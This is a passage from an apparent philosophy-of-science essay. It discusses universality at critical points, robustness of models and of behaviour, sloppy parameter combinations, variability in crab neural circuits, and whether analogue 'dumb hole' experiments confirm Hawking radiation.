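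Saatsi and Reutlinger think this argument needs a better account of what fixed points do in the explanation. For the sake of argument, they grant that physicists can't explain universality without them. But the model of a finite system only passes near the fixed point before further renormalization steps move it away. Physicists use the fixed point to calculate what happens near it and to state what the models in a class have in common, but it doesn't represent any state of the sample.

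They argue that an explanation works by showing how one thing depends on another. The renormalization group shows how critical behavior depends on dimension, symmetry and the range of the forces, but it doesn't treat the fixed point as another thing that one could vary independently. So one can use the fixed point in the explanation without believing in anything beyond finite matter, much as a surveyor can use the equator without believing in a line on the ground.

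This is a good answer to Morrison, who draws conclusions about what exists. It is a less complete answer to Batterman, whose claim is about explanation. Saatsi and Reutlinger admit that they haven't explained in terms of atoms why the space of models has the fixed points it has. They compare this to the old puzzle of Königsberg's seven bridges. Nobody could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk because each of the city's four land areas had an odd number of bridges, and a physical theory of the bridges' stone and timber doesn't need the concept of an odd number of bridges. They argue that if this is enough to make an explanation irreducible, irreducible explanations are everywhere and critical points are not special. They are probably right, but their argument only makes Batterman's claim less surprising and doesn't refute it.

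### Scale invariance from below

Franklin thinks that earlier replies, including theirs, missed the most important assumption, which is scale invariance. The renormalization group applies because a system at its critical point is scale invariant, which means it looks the same at different magnifications. Properties tied to a particular length then drop out, and the symmetry and dimension remain. If scale invariance had no explanation in terms of molecules, the antireductionists would have a strong case.

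Real samples are scale invariant only between the size of a few atoms and the correlation length or the size of the sample. Franklin calls this effective scale invariance and tries to explain it by the behavior of molecules. Boiling a liquid takes energy, the latent heat, because molecules have to escape one another's attraction. At the critical point, the molecules have enough kinetic energy to do so, and the latent heat is zero. The compressibility, which measures how much the volume changes with pressure, becomes extremely large. A bubble then needs almost no energy to grow and meets almost no resistance, so bubbles of all sizes appear and the fluid turns milky. Scale invariance requires both the zero latent heat and the extremely large compressibility. Compressibility also diverges at ordinary boiling, but the latent heat there isn't zero and the fluid isn't scale invariant.

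In a magnet well below its critical temperature, a large patch of reversed spins requires too much energy to last. At the critical temperature, this limit on patch size disappears. For Franklin, both materials must share the features that determine the exponents, but their other details can become irrelevant through different mechanisms.

He calls the argument heuristic, and it is weaker for fluids than for magnets. Latent heat and compressibility are large-scale properties, and a fluid's compressibility is a measure of how far its density variations reach, so saying that it diverges is already close to saying that there are patches of every size. Models of how bubbles form in water, which Franklin cites as progress, don't extend to the critical point. The argument is much stronger for the Ising model of magnets. A computer simulation given only the rule for neighboring spins and a temperature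 produces patches of every size at the critical temperature.

Scale invariance alone also doesn't determine the exponents. Theories that ignore fluctuations also predict zero latent heat and infinite compressibility at the critical point, but they give the wrong value of β, one half. Getting the right value still requires the renormalization group. Franklin accepts this and compares the method to calculus, a mathematical tool whose success depends on physical facts about the things it is applied to. He also assumes without argument that the symmetry and dimension have microscopic explanations. His paper therefore removes one supposed barrier to reduction but doesn't complete the reduction.

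### Fields and blocks

If the renormalization group supplies part of the explanation, it matters which version is used. *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality* (Franklin 2018) argues for Wilson's version, which uses a smooth field φ, over the version that uses blocks of spins. With blocks of spins, physicists calculate the exponent of one model after another. This doesn't explain why the exponents agree, just as explaining every rainbow separately doesn't explain why rainbows are alike. Franklin thinks physicists also need to identify a feature that all the systems share and show that it is sufficient for the shared behavior.

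The field version comes with a general rule. To a first approximation, each step multiplies the strength of a term φ^p by b^y, where

y = p − d(p − 2)/2

and d is the dimension of space. In three dimensions, y is −1 for φ⁸ and −2 for φ¹⁰, so each doubling of scale halves the first and quarters the second. Higher even powers shrink faster still. For φ⁶ the formula gives zero, and a more careful calculation is necessary to show that this term shrinks as well. The rule covers endlessly many possible terms at once, and applies to any material whose order parameter is a single number with the right symmetry, whatever its molecules are like.

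Franklin finds the block version less general. That version starts with the Ising model and shows only that certain of its couplings don't affect the exponents. Kadanoff's parameter λ can switch on an interaction between next-nearest neighbors, but nobody has constructed a similar λ that leads from a magnet to a liquid. The results also depend partly on which couplings physicists drop after each step.

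The Ising model describes a simplified fluid if its spins stand for full and empty cells. If ρ is 1 for a full cell and 0 for an empty one, substituting σ = 2ρ − 1 gives the fluid's energy the same form as a magnet's. Franklin objects that in this case the substitution, not the renormalization group, connects the two systems. The substitution doesn't extend to the other members of the universality classes, and real molecules can move in ways that full and empty cells don't represent.

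The field version is clearly more general than the block version, but Franklin overstates the difference. Blocks can also show that many lattice models, including models of fluids and alloys as well as magnets, flow to one fixed point. Franklin acknowledges that nobody knows how to write down the terms in the field version that distinguish carbon dioxide from a magnet, so nobody has shown directly that those terms shrink. He takes encouragement from crossover, where theorists have matched a term in the field theory to a physical detail, such as a crystal's preference for one axis, and correctly predicted its effects. But those terms grow, and terms that shrink are harder to match to physical details because they have so little effect near the critical point.

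### Better explanations at a higher level

Franklin is a reductionist but doesn't want to replace higher-level explanations, which are often simpler, cover more systems and continue to hold when details change. Franklin asks only for a lower-level explanation of why the higher-level dependencies hold and why it is safe to leave out the other lower-level details.

We can also tell from those reasons where the explanation stops working. As a fluid moves away from its critical point, its largest patches shrink toward the size of a few molecules. The details that were safe to ignore begin to matter, and the fluid and the magnet no longer behave alike.

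Fodor could agree with much of this, since he also wanted physics to explain the mechanisms behind higher-level laws. He and Butterfield differ mainly over how strictly to define "reduction". Batterman can still ask why different systems behave alike, but an answer can use facts about the microscopic parts. It need not use the renormalization group, since, as Franklin notes, any other method that showed which details matter and which don't could also work.

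## What makes behavior insensitive to detail away from critical points?

Many natural systems are insensitive to detail for reasons unrelated to critical points. At room temperature, equal numbers of helium atoms and nitrogen molecules exert almost the same pressure in vessels of the same size, although a nitrogen molecule is seven times as heavy as a helium atom. Crabs of one species produce nearly the same stomach rhythm, although the same nerve cell can have several times as many ion channels of a given type in one crab as in another. Physicists can explain the gas pressure without the renormalization group. Nobody knows how to apply that method to the crab's stomach rhythm.

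Scientists often call such behavior robust. They also use the word in a different sense, for a result that persists when they change their model.

### Robust results and robust behavior

Every model of a population simplifies, so a result might come from the simplifications instead of the biology. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers call this robustness analysis, and William Wimsatt extended it from models to measurements and other ways of detecting things.

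The philosopher Michael Weisberg illustrates it with a model of predators and prey. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = cVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey without predators, m is the death rate of the predators without prey, and a and c measure the effects of their encounters. The populations rise and fall around averages of m/c prey and r/a predators. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the averages are 500 prey and 100 predators. If a pesticide adds 0.1 to the death rate of both species, r falls to 0.9 and m rises to 0.6. The average number of predators then falls to 90, but the average number of prey rises to 600, even though the pesticide kills prey too.

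The model is crude, since without predators its prey would multiply forever. If the environment can support only 2,000 prey, the populations settle at 500 prey and 75 predators without the pesticide, and at 600 prey and 60 predators with it. This limit changes the numbers, but the pesticide still increases the prey population.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that such agreement isn't evidence about real populations. Anything the models all imply must be true if at least one of them is true, but biologists know that all their models are false in some respects, and false models can agree because they share a mistake. Both models above, for example, assume that a predator's catch rises in proportion to the number of prey, however many it has already eaten. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) report that critics mostly attack Wimsatt's requirement that the models be independent.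 They add that a fragile result can be at least as useful as a robust one. If a result disappears when one assumption changes, biologists know which assumption to check.

Weisberg concedes that agreement among models confirms nothing by itself. According to *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, he thinks it can help when combined with "low-level confirmation", which is separate evidence that equations of this sort can represent real populations. Robustness analysis then identifies the structure that produces the result in all the models, and biologists can look for that structure in the field. This seems right, but it means most of the evidence has to come from the field.

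Robust behavior, by contrast, is a fact about real systems, and one can observe it without a model. The critical exponents of the Ising class are robust in both senses, since different lattice models give the same values and so do measurements on different materials. Other cases are robust in only one sense. For example, many simulations might agree on a behavior that no real system shows.

### The pressure of a gas

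To explain robust behavior, one has to know when it is safe to leave out detail. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, states a condition that he calls conditional irrelevance. Let E be the outcome to explain, Y a large set of lower-level variables and X a much smaller set of higher-level ones. Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if

1. changing Y can change E,
2. changing X can change E, and
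3. once X has a fixed value, no further change in Y that is compatible with that value changes E.

The changes are interventions, meaning that someone or something sets the variable from outside. The condition is therefore about what would happen if the details were different, and a correlation in past data isn't enough to establish it.

Take four grams of helium in a 25-liter vessel. The outcome E is the pressure on the walls. Y consists of the position and velocity of every atom, which takes six numbers for each of about 6 × 10²³ atoms. X consists of the number of atoms N, the volume V and the temperature T. If m is the mass of an atom and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds, the pressure is

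p = Nm⟨v²⟩/3V = NkT/V

where k is a constant of nature. The two expressions are equal because helium's temperature is a measure of the average kinetic energy of its atoms.

The velocities of the atoms affect the pressure only through the temperature. At 300 kelvin, the square root of ⟨v²⟩ is about 1,370 meters per second, and the pressure is just under one atmosphere. If half the atoms slowed to 1,000 meters per second and the other half sped up to 1,655, the average squared speed would stay the same, and so would the temperature and pressure. If every atom instead moved 10% faster, the temperature and pressure would both rise by 21%.

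One exception would be a gas whose atoms all happened to move horizontally. They would press on the side walls but not on the ceiling, even at the same average kinetic energy. The probability of such arrangements is practically zero, and collisions would scramble the directions within a few billionths of a second. Woodward therefore also accepts weaker versions of his condition, in which the detail is irrelevant for almost all arrangements, within a certain range, or once the system has had time to settle.

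Conditional irrelevance also depends on the outcome being explained. Nitrogen would exert nearly the same pressure as the helium at the same N, V and T, but warming it by one degree at constant volume takes about 20.8 joules, compared with 12.5 for the helium. The difference arises because nitrogen molecules, unlike single atoms, can store energy by rotating. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward uses specific heats as an example of what pressure and temperature can't explain, because the explanation requires quantum mechanics.

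Woodward notes that conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that some different arrangements of atoms have the same temperature. For conditional irrelevance, all or nearly all arrangements with that temperature must produce the same pressure.

Helium meets the condition because the random differences among its atoms average out. About 10²¹ atoms strike each square centimeter of the wall in a thousandth of a second, and they are almost independent of one another, so their differences cancel to well under one part in a billion. Away from critical points, correlations usually extend only short distances, so even a small piece of material contains many nearly independent parts. Near a critical point the cancellation fails, because distant parts of the material vary together.

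Woodward doesn't expect lower-level detail to matter so little in every science. He quotes Kadanoff and the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, who imagined a world of "model chaos" in which an engineer would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. Psychology probably lies between that world and the gas. Woodward thinks that facts about neurons still affect many kinds of behavior when all the psychological variables are fixed, and that an explanation combining both would be better than a purely psychological one.

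### Removing what makes no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens starts with a detailed causal model of the phenomenon to be explained and removes whatever makes no difference to whether it happens. A review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the procedure as finding the best balance of generality, cohesion and accuracy. Removing detail makes a model more general, but the model must stay accurate enough to still imply the outcome.

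Boyle's law, for example, says that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure at a fixed temperature. Textbooks often derive it by assuming that molecules never collide with one another, although real ones collide billions of times a second. According to the Montreal Review's summary of *Depth*, Strevens holds that collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys Boyle's law, so the false assumption doesn't distort anything that matters to the explanation.

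Woodward and Strevens would leave out mostly the same details about helium, but for different reasons. Strevens thinks a detail that makes no difference doesn't belong in the explanation. Woodward claims only that omitting it makes the explanation no worse, and that people usually have to omit such details because they can't track 10²³ atoms.

Cohesion matters more when the systems are very different. For example, a gas presses on the walls of its vessel, and a crowd presses on a barrier. A model in which "either molecules or people are pushing" would cover both cases, but only by combining two separate explanations. It would fail Strevens's requirement that the systems a model covers work in causally similar ways. Woodward's condition doesn't require this similarity, although someone using it would still have to find higher-level variables that work for both systems.

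### Stiff and sloppy combinations

The velocities of atoms describe the state of a gas. A model also has parameters, such as the strength of a force or the rate of a reaction, and its predictions can be insensitive to those too. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls insensitivity to the state's details state-space compression and insensitivity to parameters parameter-space compression.

Consider a mixture of equal amounts of two radioactive substances that decay at rates a and b. The fraction left at time t is

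½(e^(−at) + e^(−bt))

With rates of 1.0 and 1.2, 33.5% is left at t = 1. If both rates rise by 0.1, only 30.3% is left. But if the first rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1, 33.3% is left, almost the same as before. The measurement therefore depends strongly on the sum of the rates and hardly at all on their difference. The second change has about 1/19 the effect of the first. Because random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of measurements, detecting it would take about 19², or roughly 360, times as many measurements.

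Physicists call the sum a stiff combination of parameters and the difference a sloppy one. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) recounts that this research began as a practical exercise in fitting parameters to data. In larger models, researchers find the stiff and sloppy combinations with the Fisher information matrix, a table g that measures how easily data could distinguish two nearby settings of the parameters. If each parameter θ_μ changes by a small amount δ_μ, the two settings lie a distance s apart, where

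s² = Σ g_μν δ_μ δ_ν

and the sum runs over all pairs of parameters. When s is well below 1, a typical measurement can't distinguish the two settings. The matrix has as many eigenvectors as there are parameters. Each is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue is large if the combination is stiff and small if it is sloppy.

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) compares the eigenvalues of several models, including a chain of chemical signals in a cell, a mixture of radioactive substances and a neural network. In each model, the eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten, falling by a roughly constant factor from one to the next. A combination of parameters whose eigenvalue is ten billion times smaller than the largest has 100,000 times less effect on the predictions and would take ten billion times as much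 data to measure.

They looked for the source of this pattern in two models that physicists already understood. One describes particles hopping along a line. At each step a particle stays put or jumps up to three places in either direction, and seven parameters give the probabilities of the seven moves. After a single step, the matrix has seven equal eigenvalues, because the number of particles at each place directly reveals one probability. After many steps the eigenvalues move apart. The table shows how they change at late times, with the third column calculated from the paper's formula.

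| What the combination controls | How its eigenvalue changes with time t | Effect of waiting 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of particles | t^(3/2) | 1,000 times larger |
| Average drift | t^(1/2) | 10 times larger |
| Speed of spreading | t^(−1/2) | 10 times smaller |
| Lopsidedness | t^(−3/2) | 1,000 times smaller |
| Weight of the tails | t^(−5/2) | 100,000 times smaller |

The diffusion equation, which describes how ink spreads in water, contains only the quantities in the first three rows. The quantities in the other rows shrink for the same reason that the higher cumulants do in the central limit theorem. Machta and colleagues point out that one can predict diffusion without knowing the shape of a water molecule, and cannot work out that shape from a diffusion measurement.

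The other model was a two-dimensional Ising model at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the magnetic field and the couplings between nearby spins. When the researchers used every spin on a 64 × 64 lattice as data, two eigenvalues were large and the rest were similar in size. They then repeatedly halved the number of spins they kept. The two large eigenvalues, which belong to the temperature and the magnetic field, hardly changed, while the others shrank at every step. Temperature and magnetic field are also the relevant parameters of the renormalization group. The split between relevant and irrelevant parameters at a critical point is therefore a special case of a pattern that also occurs in ordinary diffusion.

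Both models become insensitive to detail only when observed on a much larger scale than that of their parts. Machta and colleagues conclude that the effective theories of physics succeed because of the same hierarchy of parameters that makes models in other sciences predictive. Their case is good for physics, where they can trace the hierarchy to the ratio between the two scales. As they acknowledge, many biological models have no such ratio, and researchers can't coarse-grain them in the same systematic way. For those models, the eigenvalues show which parameter combinations matter but don't explain why the others are unimportant.

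The hierarchy also depends on what people measure. An experiment that isolates each parameter would reveal no hierarchy. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) makes the general point that without observations there is no natural distance between two parameter settings.

The matrix is also limited to small changes in the parameters of one set of equations. If one model describes two crabs with slightly different ion channels, the matrix can show that they should behave alike. It cannot be used to compare two systems that need different equations, unless someone finds a larger model that includes both.

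### One model for many neurons

Neurons allow a direct test of these ideas because researchers can measure both their parts and their behavior. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through channels in its membrane and raise the voltage, then potassium ions flow out and lower it again. The standard model of this pulse, due to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, uses a single voltage for the whole membrane. Woodward interprets the model as saying that the electric fields of individual molecules are conditionally irrelevant, meaning that once the voltage is given, they make no further difference to the shape of the pulse, though they can affect other things, such as the behavior of the neuron's branches. Some researchers infer from bursts of activity called neuronal avalanches that the cortex operates near a critical point. If they are right, whole brains may resemble magnets more closely than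 single neurons do.

Neurons also resemble one another despite having different channels. In 1948 Hodgkin injected current into single neurons from crabs and found three patterns of response. Class I neurons begin to fire very slowly and speed up smoothly as the current increases. Class II neurons need a larger current, start at a higher rate and speed up very little. Class III neurons can't keep firing. Neuroscientists have since found class I behavior in most neurons of the mammalian cortex, as well as in crustaceans. These cells are very different, as Ross (2015) stresses in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*. There are more than 100 types of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel in varying densities.

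The mathematicians Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell explained the shared behavior in 1986. Detailed models of class I neurons have many variables, but some change so quickly that one can replace them with the values they settle at. The simplified models all change from rest to repeated firing in the same way, which mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation on an invariant circle. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that any model with this kind of change can be transformed into one equation, the canonical model:

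θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

The angle θ is the neuron's position in its cycle of rest, threshold, spike and recovery, θ′ is the speed at which it moves through the cycle, and r represents the input current. If r is negative, θ stops at the resting position. If r is positive, θ keeps going around, and each circuit is one spike. A circuit takes π/√r units of time, so the neuron fires about once every 31 units when r is 0.01 and once every 16 when r is 0.04. The firing rate rises smoothly from zero, as it did in Hodgkin's experiments.

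Just above the threshold, the neuron spends nearly all its time creeping past the point where it used to rest, and the spike takes up very little of the cycle. Its speed is lowest near that point, and almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its minimum. The channels determine the parabola's width and how much current corresponds to a given r, but they don't affect the square root in the formula. This is closely related to universality at a critical point, with an exponent of one half in place of β. Explaining it doesn't require the renormalization group, because there are no fluctuations on many scales. It holds only near the threshold, because with a strong current the spike takes up much of the cycle and the channels matter again.

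Ross uses the canonical model to argue against David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who hold that a neuroscience model explains something only if its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism and its equations to causal relations between those parts. In the canonical model, no channel corresponds to the variable θ. Kaplan and Craver also argue that finding a similar pattern in other systems does nothing to explain the original one. Ross replies that neuroscientists here want to explain the similarity itself, and that their explanation fits Batterman's account of minimal models.

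She is right that a list of the channels in each neuron wouldn't explain why the neurons behave alike. But Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem covers only neurons that begin firing in a particular way, and explaining why a given neuron does so requires looking at its channels. In some models, weakening a single potassium current is enough to turn a class I neuron into class II. Most differences between channels don't matter within a class, but a few determine which class a neuron belongs to.

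### Twenty million circuits

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It keeps producing its rhythms in a dish, which makes it one of the most thoroughly studied circuits in neuroscience. In the pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second, three types of neuron known as PD, LP and PY fire bursts in that order.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder investigated how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned. They simulated it as three cells connected by seven inhibitory synapses. They used five or six versions of each cell, with different mixtures of ion channels, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, which made 20,250,000 circuits in all. About a fifth produced something like the pyloric rhythm. About 450,000 matched recordings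 from lobsters on all 15 features they checked, such as the period and the length of each burst. Some of these circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms, even though their channels and synapses were very different.

Other searches have given similar results. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, all the simulated pyloric circuits in one set fired in the same order, although seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their permitted range. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, varied eight parameters of a model of the leech's heartbeat circuit and sorted more than ten million versions by activity.

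Many different simulated lobster circuits produce the right rhythm, which is multiple realizability. But only about 2% of the simulated circuits matched the recordings on every feature, so a random change to the parameters would usually spoil the rhythm. The details of the circuit therefore matter in a way that the velocities of helium atoms do not.

The behavior depends on how the parameters combine. In *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool*, Amber Hudson and Prinz searched a database of simulated neurons and found that two membrane currents with opposing effects on a cell's activity tended to be large together or small together. A cell can have a lot of both or a little of both, much as the radioactive mixture could have one higher rate and one lower rate.

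The working circuits also seem to be connected. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* uses an artificial neural network to identify which settings of a 31-parameter pyloric model fit recordings from a crab. The researchers could then move gradually from one working circuit to a very different one while keeping the rhythm almost unchanged, though small steps off this path could destroy the rhythm. The path resembles the one in Kadanoff's definition of universality, where λ turns one magnet into another, but Woodward's imaginary human and Martian brains had no such path between them.

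Some parameters matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* compares 100 simulated circuits that all produce the pyloric rhythm. Changing synaptic strengths disrupted the rhythm less than changing the cells' own ion channels.

These results all come from models, so Orzack and Sober's objection applies to them, but measurements from real crabs provide the missing evidence. In 2006, David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder measured ion channels in identified crab neurons. They found that the same neuron's conductances varied two- to fourfold between animals with normal rhythms, about as much as the simulations suggested they could.

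Regulation is a more likely reason for these rhythms to agree than averaging, because the circuit has too few cells for averaging to be the main reason. Neurons adjust their own channels and synapses in response to their activity, so a circuit that drifts away from its normal rhythm can move back toward it. Natural selection also removes animals whose stomachs don't work. Both processes act on the rhythm itself, under the conditions in which the animals live, so there is no reason for them to make circuits agree in anything else.

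### Crabs in warm water

Temperature is a good test of how far the agreement extends, because it affects every channel and synapse at once, but by different amounts. Crabs experience large temperature changes in the sea. Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues found in 2010 that warming the crab's stomatogastric ganglion from 7 to 23 °C made the pyloric rhythm about four times as fast. Yet the relative timing of the three bursts within each cycle stayed almost the same in one animal after another.

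They went beyond that range in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012). Above 23 °C, the timing of the bursts varied more from crab to crab, and at still higher temperatures the rhythms broke down, though they recovered on cooling. Tang and his colleagues concluded that the animals' circuits had differed all along, and that the extreme temperature revealed the differences. Circuits from crabs that had lived in cold water for at least three weeks also produced less regular rhythms at high temperatures than circuits from warm-water crabs, although the two groups had been indistinguishable at moderate temperatures.

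Suppose, for example, that a rhythm requires one current to exceed another and depends only on the difference between them. One crab has currents of 5 and 3, and another has currents of 9 and 7. The difference is 2 in both, so no one could tell the crabs apart from recordings of their rhythms at this temperature. Warming then multiplies the first current by 1.5 and the second by 2. The first crab now has currents of 7.5 and 6, and its rhythm continues because the difference is still positive, at 1.5. The second crab has currents of 13.5 and 14, so its rhythm stops.

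Other disturbances can also reveal hidden differences. Jessica Haley, David Hampton and Marder reported in 2018 that the crab's stomach and heart rhythms both generally survived between pH 6.1 and 8.8, a 500-fold range in acidity. Outside that range, the stomach rhythm was more sensitive to acid and the heart rhythm to alkali. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes a gentler method, in which researchers inject current into one neuron and measure how the timing of the rhythm shifts. These shifts can reveal connection strengths that are hidden in the undisturbed rhythm.

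Gases also stop behaving alike outside certain conditions, but physicists can usually calculate where. For example, a gas departs from the ideal gas law when it is so dense that its molecules take up a noticeable part of the volume. For the crab, researchers had to warm the circuits to find out where they stopped behaving alike, and they could not reliably predict the temperature at which one animal's rhythm would fail from the temperature at which another's did.

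## Can universality support an inference from a system we can study to one we cannot?

Researchers can warm the circuit that produces a crab's stomach rhythm and see when the rhythm fails. Some systems can't be tested this way because they are out of reach or never behave the same way twice. Universality seems to help here, since physicists can use measurements on a magnet to predict the critical exponent of a fluid nobody has measured. Philosophers have closely examined two attempts to extend this kind of prediction, one to black holes and one to stock-market crashes.

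### Black holes made of sound

A black hole is a region whose gravity is so strong that not even light can leave it, and its boundary is called the horizon. In 1975 the physicist Stephen Hawking published a calculation predicting that black holes nevertheless give off heat, now known as Hawking radiation. Larger black holes give off colder radiation. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the temperature would be about 60 billionths of a kelvin, far colder than the faint radiation that fills all of space, which is at 2.7 kelvin. Nobody has detected Hawking radiation from a black hole, and it is unlikely that anyone will.

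In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying sound instead of light. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) illustrates his idea with a draining bathtub and a loudspeaker below the drain. Where the water runs down faster than sound travels through it, no sound can get out, and this creates a horizon for sound. Physicists call such a flow a dumb hole, in the sense of "mute".

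The resemblance shows up in the equations. The equation for small ripples of sound contains the quantity

c² − v²

where c is the speed of sound and v is the speed of the flow. The equation for a field around a black hole of mass M contains, in the same place,

c² − 2GM/r

where c is now the speed of light, G is the constant of gravitation and r is the distance from the center. Both quantities are zero at the horizon. With a suitable density and a flow that speeds up toward the center as 1/√r, the two equations have the same form. Hawking's calculation then applies to the fluid as well. It predicts a faint hiss of phonons, the quantum particles of sound, at a temperature that depends on how steeply the flow speed changes at the horizon.

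Jeff Steinhauer reported observing this effect in 2016 in a Bose–Einstein condensate in which sound travels less than a millimeter per second. The phonons should appear in pairs, one on each side of the horizon, and Steinhauer measured the correlation between the two sides. Nobody could do this with a black hole, since nothing comes back from inside. Earlier experiments in water tanks had produced only a related effect, in which experimenters stimulate the emission by sending in waves. Nobody had reproduced Steinhauer's result when Crowther and colleagues wrote, but his group has since published further measurements that agree with the predicted temperature.

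### Waves shorter than the theory allows

Hawking's calculation uses known physics at distances where physicists don't expect it to hold. As radiation climbs away from the horizon, its waves stretch. For a black hole with the Sun's mass, the stretching grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 20 microseconds. Radiation that leaves two thousandths of a second after the black hole forms, and ends up with a wavelength of tens of kilometers, must have started with a wavelength shorter than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ meters. At that scale, quantum effects of gravity should matter, and physicists have no established theory of them. Unruh has called such calculations mathematically unimpeachable but "nonsense physically".

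This is known as the trans-Planckian problem. Repeated coarse-graining shrinks microscopic differences at a critical point, but the stretching near a horizon carries microscopic physics up to large scales, so we can't assume that the radiation is insensitive to microscopic physics.

Dumb holes have a similar problem. Their sound waves, traced back toward the horizon, become shorter than the distance between atoms, where the equations of a smooth fluid fail. But physicists know how the atoms behave, and calculations show that the radiation still occurs. Unruh and Schützhold, in *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect*, give three general conditions under which it does. There must be a preferred frame of reference, that of a freely falling observer, the shortest waves must start in their lowest-energy state, and they must change gradually. Unruh and Schützhold also found counterexamples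 that "do not appear to be unphysical or artificial", with radiation very different from Hawking's. They therefore regard it as an open question whether real black holes radiate.

### Does the experiment count as evidence?

In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2017), Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argue that dumb holes could still provide evidence about black holes. Their argument has five conditions:

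1. One theory describes the fluid accurately enough for the purpose.
2. Another theory, the one Hawking used, does the same for the black hole.
3. The equations of the two theories have the same form.
4. We can't observe the behavior of interest in the black hole.
5. We can produce the corresponding behavior in the fluid.

They infer that the black hole behaves in the corresponding way. The shared form of the equations isn't enough to support this inference, because the atoms of the fluid may differ in some important way from whatever replaces smooth spacetime at the Planck length. Dardashti and colleagues therefore add universality as a reason to think these differences don't affect the radiation. The support for universality is partly theoretical, from calculations like Unruh and Schützhold's, and the rest would come from experiments. If condensates, water and light in glass fibers all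 showed the effect, it would evidently not depend on what the medium is made of.

In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), Thébault contrasts this with ordinary analogy. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that the compound meperidine made the tails of mice curl into an S, as morphine does. This was a good hint that it might also relieve pain, but doctors learned that it does by giving it to patients. Thébault thinks an analogue experiment can provide more than a hint if it has external validity, which means that we can learn about the systems of interest from a result about the laboratory system.

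Crowther and colleagues reply that the argument begs the question. If the theory Hawking used describes black holes accurately, as the second condition says, then black holes radiate, which is what the experiment was supposed to help establish. Dumb holes can support the claim that anything this theory describes accurately will radiate, but not the claim that actual black holes do. A physicist who treats a pendulum and an electrical circuit as the same kind of system can check that both oscillate in the same way, but nobody can check whether a black hole radiates.

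The theory, which places quantum fields on a curved spacetime, has little other support. Apart from Hawking radiation, its main specific prediction concerns density variations in the early universe. Observations agree with that prediction, but the prediction also depends on inflation, a disputed account of the universe's first moments. The universality calculations make assumptions about black holes too. Unruh and Schützhold assume a preferred frame, which violates a symmetry of relativity at the Planck scale, and experiments have made such violations look unlikely.

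Dardashti, Thébault, Winsberg and Stephan Hartmann restated the original trio's argument in terms of probability in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). Let X be the claim that the radiation is insensitive to short-distance physics in both fluids and black holes, and let M be the claim that the theory Hawking used describes black holes. They prove that a successful experiment makes M more probable if X makes both M and the success more probable.

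Suppose someone gives X a probability of 50%, and gives M 80% if X is true and 40% if it is false. M then starts at 60%. Suppose the experiment has a 90% chance of success if X is true and a 50% chance if it is false. One success raises X to 64% and M to 66%. After ten independent successes in different media, X is nearly certain and M is at about 80%, and more successes cannot raise it above 80%. If someone instead gives M 60% whether or not X is true, the experiments leave M at 60%.

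All the evidence about black holes therefore depends on the link between X and M. Crowther and colleagues object that drawing this link presupposes that black holes probably belong with the fluids. They compare the problem to asking whether a nation organized like a mind could be conscious. Observing thousands of conscious people won't persuade anyone who doubts that organization is what matters for consciousness.

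The charge of circularity seems too strong for the probabilistic version, since giving a link some probability doesn't assume the conclusion. The experiments could also have made Hawking's calculation look less trustworthy, if atoms had destroyed the radiation in every fluid. But the 80% and 40% in the example have to come from knowledge of black holes, not from the laboratory, and physicists have little of the relevant knowledge. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022) take a middle position in *What is so special about analogue simulations?* They treat the experiments as ordinary arguments from analogy, which they think can provide some confirmation without any new form of inference.

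### Six criteria for a universality argument

Thébault also coauthored *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault 2018), which assesses the universality arguments themselves much less favorably. Gryb, Palacios and Thébault take the renormalization group as the model of a good argument and draw six criteria from it. They use "robustness" for insensitivity to microscopic differences within one type of system, such as the differences that rival theories of quantum gravity would make to a black hole. They reserve "universality" for insensitivity to differences between types, such as black holes that form from stars and idealized ones that have always existed. They then apply the criteria to three arguments about Hawking radiation.

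One argument uses the equivalence principle, by which gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small region. In theory, a detector that accelerates through empty space registers heat, and this result survives some changes to short-distance physics. A detector hovering just outside a horizon should therefore register heat too. But Hawking radiation arrives far from the horizon and much later, and nearly all of it comes from extremely short waves that the argument doesn't cover.

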